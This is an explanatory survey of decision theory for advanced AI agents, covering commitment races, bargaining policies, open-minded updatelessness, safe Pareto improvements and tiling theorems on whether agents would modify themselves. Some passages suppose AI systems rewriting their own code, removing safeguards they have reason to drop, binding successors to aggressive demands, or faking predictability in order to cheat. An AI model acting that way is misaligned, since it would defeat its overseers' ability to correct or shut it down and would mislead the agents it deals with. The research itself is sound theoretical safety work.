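Yudkowsky doubted that capable agents would race to commit at all. He argued that a commitment helps only if the other side responds to it foolishly, and he described a policy that removes the incentive to commit. Two players, Ann and Ben, share $10 if they agree on a division and otherwise get nothing. Ann considers $5 each fair. If Ben insists on $6, she agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he averages just under $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. She can keep his average below $5 for any larger demand in the same way. The actual probabilities and payoffs are slightly below the limits shown in the table.

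| Ben demands | Ann agrees with probability | Ben's average | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

In Chicken, Ann could apply the same idea by going straight against a committed opponent slightly more than one time in 13. If she does so with probability *r*, Ben gets 3 − 13*r* on average by committing, which is less than the 2 he gets when both swerve. If he knows her policy and chooses his best response, he won't commit.

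The policy leaves Ann worse off if Ben has committed anyway. She then averages about 0.15 instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving, with about a 1 in 13 chance of a crash. Suppose all her opponents would commit against a driver who always yields, but some would drop their commitment because of her penalty. She gains 1 against each opponent who drops it and loses about 0.85 against each of the others, so the penalty is worthwhile only if more than 11/24 of her opponents, or about 46 percent, would drop their commitment. Whether she should deter commitments therefore depends on her prior, as does whether she should make them.

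Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You and I are alone on an island, and you have a bomb that would kill us both. You are known to carry out your threats, so you can force me to work for you. If I could become someone who always ignores threats, and you could see this, you would have no reason to threaten me and I would be free. But suppose I become such a person, and you forget that I have changed and threaten to blow us up unless I give you a coconut. I ignore the threat and we both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to ignore this one. An updateless agent would also ignore the threat and die, but it would reject Parfit's distinction between the disposition and the act.

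Yudkowsky's policy reduces but does not eliminate the damage when two agents disagree about fairness. If Ben sincerely believes that he deserves $6, he and Ann will get nothing about one time in six. Ben might also have a policy of his own that, like Ann's, is meant to make the other person adapt. One reader pointed out that he could check what Ann considers fair and penalise her according to how far it is from his own view. Her best response would then be to adopt his standard.

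Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would not reward opponents for trying to outmanoeuvre them in this way. The reader accepted that such agents could all behave like this, but asked why one should expect them to, since refusing to reward these attempts is itself a view about fairness that others may not share. Yudkowsky later agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory.

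Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he worried that the first powerful AI systems might not be among them. Developers might build a system on the standard theories of rational choice, or it might pick up a crude version of those theories early in training and make commitments before it learned to reason better. He was still fairly optimistic, because people also handle threats imperfectly and yet form governments that suppress most kidnapping.

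### Whether agents have to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) rejects the premise that agents are under pressure to commit before they can think. On this view, an agent can think about the problem for as long as it likes, provided it has committed by the time it reads and verifies the other side's commitment.

This is a good reply to the idea that whoever finishes first must win. If Ann and Ben have sealed commitments that neither can predict, neither loses anything by thinking for an hour. The reply is weaker if they can predict each other, because Ann may work out Ben's commitment while she is thinking about what to do. To avoid this, she would have to think about bargaining in general without thinking about Ben in particular. Kokotajlo has similarly suggested that AI systems could put off thinking about what hostile agents are likely to do until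 they have found a good way to bargain.

Another reader thought that an updateless agent never needs to commit early, because when someone threatens it, it can work out what it would have committed to had it considered the matter beforehand with its present intelligence, and do that. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on what the imagined earlier self knows. If the earlier self knows that the threat is coming whatever it does, it will plan to give in. If it knows too little, it may choose a policy that the agent can now see is foolish. Soto found the same trade-off between learning and strategic advantage in mathematics.

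An outside rule could also give agents more time. Under one proposal, a commitment can become binding only after a fixed period, when each agent confirms or withdraws it in light of what others have decided. Ann and Ben would both see the coming crash and could back out. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the delay could start a new race. The rule also would not restrain agents that can bind themselves outside the protocol.

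### Revising the prior for new possibilities

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers what an agent should do if it commits early and later thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. In the paper's version of Chicken, Alice plays against a predictor. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

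At first, Alice can conceive only of a predictor that foresees her policy and chooses its best response. She therefore adopts a policy of always going straight and expects the predictor to swerve. Instead, the predictor goes straight. Her prior gave this no probability, but it now occurs to her that the predictor might be "crazy", going straight whatever her policy.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its old policy and crashes. An open-minded one works out what its original prior should have been if it had thought of crazy predictors, and switches to the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that the probability of a crazy predictor should have been *c*, her expected payoff is −10*c* for going straight and −1 for swerving, so she should swerve if *c* is above 0.1.

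This differs from ordinary updating because Alice revises her prior to include possibilities she had missed, but doesn't use what she observes to learn which of them is real. Suppose the predictor has gone straight and Alice decides that *c* should have been 5 percent. A normal predictor would have swerved if it foresaw that she would go straight, so this one is almost certainly crazy. An updateful agent would therefore swerve. Open-minded Alice still goes straight and crashes, because going straight was best under a prior of 5 percent.

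Open-mindedness could save Ann and Ben if they had promised to go straight but could still steer. When Ann sees that Ben has also committed, she might realise for the first time that other drivers could reason exactly as she did. Suppose she decides that she should have set *d* at 0.8 instead of 0.95. With that value, committing would have been worth 0.4 and waiting 1.8, so she gives up her commitment. If Ben does the same, each gets 2. If only Ann reconsiders, she gets 1 and he gets 3, so each would prefer the other to be the open-minded one.

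A normal predictor can exploit Alice in a similar way. If it knows she is open-minded, it can go straight in order to make her think of crazy predictors. If her revised *c* is above one in ten, she swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. One always follows the revised prior, while the other keeps the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable.

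They prefer the first version. If Alice decides that *c* should have been 20 percent, refusing to swerve is worth −2 by her revised prior and swerving is worth −1. Refusing would mean accepting a one-in-five risk of a crash to deny other predictors a small advantage.

One reader objected that the race continues as long as agents can influence what others become aware of. Another held that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value, because it does what would have been best by the prior it now thinks it should have had. This answers the second reader only by the standard of the revised prior. It leaves the first objection largely unanswered, because a rival can still choose which possibilities to bring to the agent's attention, and when.

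The agent also needs a rule for setting its new prior. One rule leaves the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Critics have also pointed out that discovering a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. They acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

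### Making clashes less costly

Agents might also keep their aggressive demands and change what happens when those demands clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) considered players who send representatives to play for them. The players can agree to limit the strategies their representatives consider and to give them goals that differ from the players' own. Such a change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves no player worse off, however the representatives would have played, and sometimes leaves a player better off. The players don't need to estimate how likely a clash is.

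Suppose Ann and Ben send automated drivers to play Chicken, and fit both cars with brakes that stop them just before a collision. A stop is worth 0 to each of them, whereas a crash would be worth −10. They instruct the drivers to treat a stop as a crash, so to the drivers the new game has the same structure as the old one. If the drivers play games with the same structure in the same way, they will swerve or go straight just as before. Ann and Ben then get 0 instead of −10 whenever the cars would have crashed, and their other payoffs stay the same.

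The instruction about stops is essential. If the drivers valued a stop at 0, committing would be worth 3*d* and waiting would still be worth 1 + *d*. They would then commit whenever *d* exceeded 1/2 rather than 11/12, and the brakes would make clashes more common.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also showed that, under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, finding these improvements is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The two sides also have to agree on the new instructions, which may be difficult if several improvements are available and each side prefers a different one.

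In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether players with ordinary probabilistic beliefs would choose such improvements for themselves. Their players submit programs that read each other's code, and each player picks the best program by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In one example, Ann's and Ben's AI assistants try to schedule a meeting between them. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and Ann and Ben each get 0.

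Ann expects Ben's program to give way if it faces a program that always chooses the first slot, and to demand the second slot otherwise. She therefore submits a program that always chooses the first. Ben reasons the same way and submits one that always chooses the second, so they never meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation* step to such programs. Ann's new program contains her old one as a default. It checks whether Ben's program can also renegotiate and, if so, works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If they would mismatch and both programs propose the same improvement, say the third slot, both choose it, and Ann and Ben each get 1 instead of 0. Otherwise, Ann's program does what her default would have done.

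This gives Ann a reason to renegotiate even if she wants to bargain hard. Her new program treats an opponent that won't renegotiate exactly as her old one did. She could lose only if some opponents punished programs for being willing to renegotiate, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen. Under that assumption, a player always expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as with one that doesn't renegotiate.

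Ann could still weaken her position by accepting a fallback that is too generous to Ben. In Chicken, if Ann has committed to going straight, Ben would normally swerve and get 1, while Ann gets 3. If a clash led to a fallback worth 2 to each of them, Ben would go straight and both would get 2. If the fallback gives him only 1, he gains nothing by going straight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues generalize this idea. They take the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Under assumptions like the earlier one, each player always expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to that point. This would guarantee each player a payoff of 1 in both the scheduling game and Chicken. It also partly solves the problem of choosing among improvements, because the players don't have to agree on anything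 better.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in games where the players' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which both choose well by their own lights and still do no better than the guaranteed minimum. A guaranteed fallback could even make a poor outcome more common. Suppose a clash in Chicken is worth 1 to each driver, and Ann thinks Ben will swerve with probability *d*. Committing is then worth 1 + 2*d* to her and waiting is worth 1 + *d*, so she commits however small *d* is. Two cautious drivers who would have waited and got 2 each would now commit and get 1. The theorem allows this because it compares each program with a renegotiating version of the same program, and here the fallback changes which program the driver wants as her default. Losing 1 is worthwhile if the alternative is a serious risk of −10, but not if both drivers would have been cautious anyway.

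The guarantee also assumes that each player can read the other's code exactly and confirm that it contains a renegotiation step. Later work has looked for improvements that require less. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises whose violation anyone watching the game could detect, such as disarmament, in which a player promises not to use certain actions. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) considered an outsider who chooses which game others will play. The outsider usually can't tell which equilibrium each game would lead to, but may be able to show that one game is better by assuming that certain outcomes in one correspond to certain outcomes in the other.

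In 2026, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the London group where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote their paper, still considered such clashes an open problem. In one of their examples, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A renegotiation clause could prevent a fight here without either system having to predict the other, because each can attach the clause to its demand when it commits. The clause helps only if both systems have thought of it by then and have named compatible fallbacks.

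## Proofs that an updateless agent would not change itself, 2025–2026

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of modification: one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An AI system that locks its successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource therefore doesn't trust the successor to choose for itself. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might reject every change on one list but want a change on another. An agent that exists over time is a series of decision-makers, one for each moment at which it chooses, and it *tiles* if the earlier ones trust the later ones.

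Causal decision theory fails this test. An agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take only the opaque box, if the predictor hadn't yet examined it. This would be a practical problem in an AI system that could edit its own code, because the system might soon abandon the theory, and whatever its designers had proved about its behaviour would then no longer apply.

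Safeguards, too, are of little use if the system has a reason to remove them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. A safeguard is unlikely to last by itself, because any property that gives the system a reason to keep the safeguard must last too. Demski and his colleagues therefore study whole designs.

Demski and colleagues hope to extend the work to trust between humans and AI systems. They want to know whether people who built an AI according to some proposal would have cause to wish they had built it differently, and whether the AI would be content to let people shut it down or change it. They admit that their theorems are a long way from practical advice on either question. They begin with the easiest case, an idealised agent's trust in its own later decisions.

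### The obstacle in Löb's theorem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor with the same rule and axioms. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that if the successor can prove an action safe, then the action is safe.

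It seems that an agent should at least believe that if its own axioms prove an action safe, the action is safe. But by Löb's theorem, which also implies that two FairBots cooperate, the axioms can prove this about an action only if they already prove that the action is safe. If the agent could prove it for every action, it could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent could check each of the successor's actions itself, but then it would have little reason to build the successor. It could also approve a successor with weaker axioms, if its own include an extra axiom that the weaker ones are reliable. That successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Leaving itself unchanged doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent that acts tomorrow is also a successor with the same axioms. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes this line of research as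 a search for conditions under which agents can reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

Without proving that its successor is safe, an agent that maximises expected utility can leave the successor unchanged if it expects at least as much utility from that as from changing it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles, meaning that it would choose to leave its successor unchanged. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published such a proof for updateless decision theory, even though an updateless agent should have no use for commitments, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. They describe their own proofs as preliminary sketches.

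### Self-modification in a fair world

In their model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to respond to particular observations in particular ways. Suppose that in the game with the red and green buttons, which pays $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice, the agent can also press green the first time and rewire itself to press green the second time. Every self-modifying action has a lookalike that leaves the agent unchanged, and no outsider can tell the two apart. In this game, the lookalike is to press green and only pretend to rewire itself.

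Suppose a policy is to rewire at the first press and then press red. The agent will never press red, because the rewiring overrides that step. The *effective policy*, eff(π), describes what the agent will actually do. To find it, one replaces a self-modifying action with its lookalike, writes the forced response into the policy, and repeats until no self-modifying actions are left. In this case, the effective policy is to press green both times. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends and that the order of replacements doesn't matter, so they exclude endless loops and modifications that contradict each other. They also assume that modifications never fail.

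The theorems also require the world to be *fair*. If the environment punished agents for leaving themselves unchanged, no decision theory would tile. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python. The exact condition, *Policy Fairness*, is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility:

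if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u given π₁] = E[u given π₂].

Omega is fair by this standard because it responds only to what the agent would do, whereas the copy-only program in the prisoner's dilemma is unfair because it responds to its opponent's source code. An agent facing that program has a good reason to rewrite its own code to match.

The proof for UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, is short. Let π be any policy that includes a self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) therefore have the same expected utility. Since every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without self-modification, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the button game, the agent can get $10 either by rewiring itself or by pressing green twice. The agent could still be indifferent, in which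 case the theorem doesn't determine what it does.

This proof uses the agent's own expectations, so the theorem holds for any prior, however poor. In the version of Chicken where a crash means a loss of 10, Ann gave Ben a 95 percent chance of swerving, so committing to go straight looked better to her than waiting. If someone offers to turn her into a driver who waits, she will decline. Ben has the same prior about her, so he declines too, and they crash. Even as Ben's car comes straight at her, Ann judges her policy by her prior, so she still doesn't want to change. The theorem shows only that both drivers endorse their own way of deciding. Their priors may still be poor, and other drivers may respond badly to their policies.

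In Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, a decision problem can depend on what an agent would do in various situations but not on its code, which rules out opponents like the copy-only program. A problem is *calibrated* for an agent if the agent's probabilities match what happens when the agent actually faces the problem. By this standard, Ann's 95 percent is badly calibrated if the drivers she meets reason as she does.

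In a problem that meets the relevant version of this condition, an updateless agent with the right prior for that problem does at least as well on average as any other agent. Demski doesn't think that real agents will always be calibrated. They can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and standard updating doesn't guarantee that they will correct their mistakes. He would therefore give up calibration only in exchange for realistic guarantees about what agents can learn.

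### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

Demski and colleagues find the proof for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because a single maximisation fixes everything the agent will do. Its later selves make no decisions of their own, so the agent has nobody to trust. Even if the agent repeated the calculation at each decision, it would do no significant reasoning about its other selves. They also consider such an agent unrealistic, since a powerful agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in one calculation and has to do some new thinking after it observes something.

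They therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean Principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a good theorem about trust should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. Similarly, a programmer who can't predict her chess program's moves can still trust it because she expects them to be better than her own.

UDT 1.0 is a more promising candidate because it chooses each response separately while uncertain about the others. This is also why it can fail in the button game. If its prior gives the second press a 90 percent chance of being red, then at the first press it values red at $4.50, green at $1 and rewiring itself at $10. It strictly prefers rewiring, so it doesn't tile in this game.

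One way to prove a theorem for UDT 1.0 is to assume that such cases don't arise. *Policy Coordination* is the assumption that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each response in it also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response when judged separately. This assumption fails in the button game, where pressing green twice is worth $10, as much as the agent gets by rewiring, but the first green press looks worth only $1 when judged separately.

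If the assumption holds, the theorem follows quickly. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Each response in the effective policy must look at least as good as the actual response, and none of the responses in the effective policy is self-modifying. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying response. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it nearly stipulates that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to trust its decisions because of what it knows about how it makes them.

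Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 does more of this, under five assumptions. It is easiest to follow with two decisions, one today and one tomorrow, and a self-modification available today that would determine tomorrow's action. *Argmax* means the option with the highest value.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the response it fixes is not itself self-modifying |
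| Fine-Grained Fairness | Fixing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it and giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from doing "whatever belongs to the best pair of actions" tomorrow as the best pair is worth |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action that looks best tomorrow, judged separately, also belongs to the best pair |
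| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will do whatever its decision rule picks, though it needn't know what that will be |

The proof begins with the value of a self-modification and shows that some ordinary action today is worth at least as much:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as a particular pair of actions, namely its lookalike today and the fixed response tomorrow.
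2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than some ordinary action today, given that tomorrow the agent does whatever belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, whatever belongs to the best pair is also whatever looks best tomorrow when judged separately.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to do whatever looks best tomorrow, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of an ordinary action today.

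The fourth step fails in the button game. Red looks best for the second press when that press is judged separately, but green is part of the best pair of presses. The agent knows it will follow its rule, and it has reason to expect that the rule will pick red.

Faith in Joint Argmax can fail even if the two decisions are unrelated. Suppose an agent that makes deliveries will choose one of a thousand routes tomorrow. By its prior, the best route is worth $90, but the agent hasn't yet worked out which route that is. For each route, the agent has a self-modifying action that would commit it to that route today. The assumption requires the agent to expect at least $90 from "whichever route turns out best". If it expects only $84, because it isn't sure how good the best route will be, the action that commits it to the $90 route is worth $6 more to it than keeping the choice open.

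Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. An agent that overestimated the value of tomorrow's choice, expecting $200 from it, would also satisfy the assumption, but would trust itself for a bad reason.

Limited Self-Modification excludes the changes that matter most for safety, such as replacing the whole decision procedure. Demski and colleagues think they can relax it considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

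The proof also assumes that the agent has expectations about its own expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible.

### What an agent with limited computing power needs

A realistic agent has to calculate what it will do, and until it finishes, it is uncertain about its own choices just as it is about distant digits of pi. Demski and colleagues therefore want a tiling theorem for agents that use logical induction, the market in mathematical statements. The market's early prices can be almost anything, so they want the agent to rely on those prices no more than necessary. It should act as if it had updated whenever its response in one situation affects neither the payoffs in other situations nor the probability of those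 situations.

An ordinary updateless agent does this automatically, as it did with the practice tosses before Omega's game. For an agent that is still calculating, nobody has worked out how to state the condition, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation. Thinking for longer changes many of the agent's prices at once, and the change can't be summarized as a list of newly learned facts. Demski and colleagues propose treating the complete list of prices as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list.

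This doesn't work directly because the lists are too long. On any given day, the market prices only a limited number of statements. A statement listing all of tomorrow's prices would be far longer than any of these, so the agent has no sensible probability for it. Without such probabilities, the agent can't average over the possible lists to find out how good a policy is.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy in unpublished work, which he called *Bayesian logical induction*. Apart from some rounding, it leaves the market's prices for short statements alone. It then sets the probabilities of the very long statements so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on learning the new price list. If the agent learned that tomorrow's list prices a statement at 90 cents, its probability for the statement would become 0.9. Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible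 prices. If *φ* is a statement and *Q* is a possible price list for tomorrow, then

P(φ) = Σ_Q P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ).

For example, suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today. The agent might think tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 90 cents or 10 cents, since the average, ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, equals today's price.

But the agent could also satisfy the equation by being certain that tomorrow's list will be identical to today's. If any price then changed, the agent would have assigned that change a probability of zero, and it can't update on such an event in the standard way. Its prices for short statements would probably also conflict with this certainty, since the market can learn that prices move. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's rules are incomplete.

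An updateless agent also has to judge what would happen if it responded to one of these enormous price lists with a particular action. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more rules would help. The first is that the agent's expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations for each. The second, which Soto suggested, is that an agent that believes something about every case should believe it about each particular case, even one that takes a very long statement to describe. They haven't proved a tiling theorem from these rules, and Soto and Demski's earlier attempt to combine logical induction with updatelessness didn't lead to one either. Demski and colleagues expect that even a theorem of this kind would be "woefully unrealistic".

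### Learning to trust later choices

Demski's second paper on tiling, *Communication & Trust*, removes an idealisation that remained in the first. He explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) that the first paper put self-modifying actions in a separate class, with known effects that were certain to occur. In the second, the agent assigns some probability to any action disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a real robot, which can damage its circuits by accident. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace its main idea to Scott Garrabrant, who was excited about letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski started from an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, and used the language model Claude 4 to help work out the details.

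An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption that caused trouble for the delivery agent. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it was written later, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed it. The author is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the note is on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects.

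The note first bounds the effect of an error in the agent's faith. If the agent undervalues its later choice by some amount and the other assumptions hold exactly, no self-modification can look better to it by more than that amount. The delivery agent undervalued its later choice by $6, so it would pay at most $6 to fix its route.

Next, the note has the agent face the same decisions over and over. The agent learns by a method from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's work on bounded rationality. It considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a certain reward, and it keeps testing those that promise more than it expects to get. Let *εₜ* be the amount by which the agent's pair of actions in round *t* falls short of the best pair. The note argues that

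(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / T → 0 as T grows,

and that the agent's preference for modifying itself also averages out to zero.

Showing that the average shortfall goes to zero is a weak guarantee, because the agent only has to replace its decision procedure once, and that mistake can be permanent. Suppose the shortfall is $6 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero in all the others. It occurs ten times in the first thousand rounds, for an average of 6 cents per round, and the average keeps falling. Yet there is never a round after which the agent is sure to be content with its decision procedure.

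The note needs something more to secure Action Coordination, and it offers three options. One requires that a single action today be best whatever the agent does tomorrow, and that today's choice not be evidence about tomorrow's. The second condition matters in a case where action A is worth 0.9 if another of the agent's decisions goes well and 0.2 if it goes badly, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 either way. But if choosing A is a sure sign that the other decision will go badly, and choosing B that it will go well, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. The button game fails the first condition, because red goes best with red and green goes best with green.

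The agent also does not need this independence if it can verify that the action it takes is the best reply to every action it might take at the other decision. It then has no lasting wish to change itself, but its policy may be worse than one it never considered admissible.

The most ambitious option is a commitment to explore. The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of the rounds. If it played the button game many times, it would press green twice in enough of the rounds to learn that doing so pays $10. Exploration was an obstacle in an earlier essay, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, because its proof works only if the agent always picks what looks best. In the note, exploration becomes so rare that it no longer affects the average.

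This route depends on each pair's average payoff staying the same and on the agent surviving its experiments, some of which might be the equivalent of a crash in Chicken. According to the note, an agent with only one round can't use it. It therefore doesn't help in a single encounter with a rival, where commitment races do the most damage.

The proof has another gap for an agent whose beliefs change. It compares modifying with not modifying at the prices of a single round, so it doesn't cover an agent that expects its later self to judge policies by different prices. Demski's eventual learner was in that position when it foresaw that it would stop paying Omega after a year and wanted to bind itself to keep paying. An appendix contains a smaller mistake. Its example is meant to show that the note's conditions are weaker than full independence between decisions, but it violates one of those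 conditions. The note also leaves open what happens when a successor has its own market, as a newly built AI system presumably would.

Abram Demski has since planned a project on trust between reasoners with different beliefs, which the research programme MATS describes on its page about him. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents progress by AI, and the project aims to find out when one should trust the other. Both inductors are updateful. Demski had written in *Coherent Care* that assuming a prior seems to have drawbacks when an agent's concepts can change, and that such changes seem important for understanding trust between humans and AI systems.

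## Whether advanced agents end up updateless

The tiling theorems are about agents that are already updateless and would stay that way. Tristan Cook's sketch of how agents might become updateless divides an agent's life into three phases. He calls it mostly speculation and endorses only its rough outline.

In the first phase, an agent learns but can't yet modify itself. It has little self-awareness, hardly models other agents, and decides more or less unconsciously. Because it updates on everything, it gets better at achieving its aims and increasingly chooses actions for their consequences. The phase ends when the agent can consider modifying itself.

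In the second phase, the agent still updates, but it also reasons about its own way of deciding and thinks in great detail about other agents, including some it may never meet. Cook considers this combination unstable, because an agent that can rewrite itself will soon do so once it sees the advantage of a commitment.

In the third phase, the agent has made irreversible commitments that make it more predictable to other agents, and it has settled into game-theoretic equilibria with them. It may belong to a coalition whose members all run the same algorithm. It has used all the matter it can reach and developed every technology it can, so it has nothing left to learn, and it lasts for trillions of years. Cook expects it to be updateless or bound by a patchwork of commitments that works in a similar way. It may pursue a compromise between its own goals and those of others, reached by *acausal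 trade*, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by working out what the others would do. It corrects errors and stops any part of itself from reasoning freely about consequences again.

He also rates how well an observer could predict the agent and its surroundings, given all the empirical facts or only some of them.

| Phase | Decisions, all facts | Decisions, some facts | Surroundings, all facts | Surroundings, some facts |
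|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | High | Medium | Low to medium | Slightly lower |
| Modelling others | Low | Low to medium | High | High |
| Settled | High | High | High | High |

In the second phase, decisions are hard to predict because they depend on long chains of reasoning about what other agents are thinking. The surroundings are easier to predict, since capable agents converge on the same efficient designs. One pair of ratings can't be right as it stands, because knowing fewer facts can't make an agent's decisions easier to predict.

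There is a more serious gap between the second and third phases. Cook says the commitments may depend on fairly arbitrary priors about things the agents have little evidence about. Commitments made that way can conflict, as they did when the two drivers both went straight. The sketch doesn't explain how such agents would reach equilibria rather than lasting conflicts.

Cook's prediction is also separate from whether updatelessness is rational and whether anyone should build updateless agents. An agent could be right by its own standards to bind itself, even if its builders have good reason to wish it hadn't. Updatelessness could also spread because agents that have it take resources from agents that don't, even if no one could justify it.

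### Why an updating agent would bind itself

The best reason to expect advanced agents to become updateless is that updateful agents would choose to. Cole Wyeth, a co-author of the 2025 paper on reflective oracles, criticizes updatelessness but accepts this point. In his example, Omega tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have turned down the $10. Turning down the $10 is therefore worth $500 on average as a policy, while taking it is worth $5. An updateful agent that sees tails will take the $10, so if it hears about the game beforehand, it will want to rewrite itself so that it refuses.

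*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify itself if it takes the effects of modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, does have an incentive to modify itself. The theorem gives a reason to expect agents in Cook's second phase to keep their goals, but it doesn't remove the incentive to become updateless. It assumes that a modification matters only through the actions it leads to, whereas Omega also responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

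Agents that others can predict are also easier to deal with, as the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code show. An agent might instead try to look predictable and then cheat. A reader of Soto's essay suggested that it could make its decision depend on obscure details of its own past, or on a random number, so that simulating it would take too much computation. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that Omega wrongly expects to pay gets $1,000 on tails and loses nothing on heads, for an average of $500, compared with $450 for an agent that really pays. If Omega sees through the trick, the agent gets nothing, so cheating is worthwhile only if it works more than 90 percent of the time, even before counting the computation it requires. Being predictable therefore looks better than cheating in this game, although a smaller prize would make cheating more attractive.

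Finally, an agent should lose less by fixing a policy after it has learned more. A policy can specify a response to any discovery the agent foresees, so the agent can regret fixing one only if it discovers something it didn't foresee. If such discoveries become rarer with experience, it may eventually be worth the remaining risk for the agent to bind itself to a policy.

### Only from that moment on

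An agent that makes itself updateless in this way judges policies by what it believes when it makes the change, not by the prior it started with, because it has no reason to give anything up for benefits in worlds it has already ruled out.

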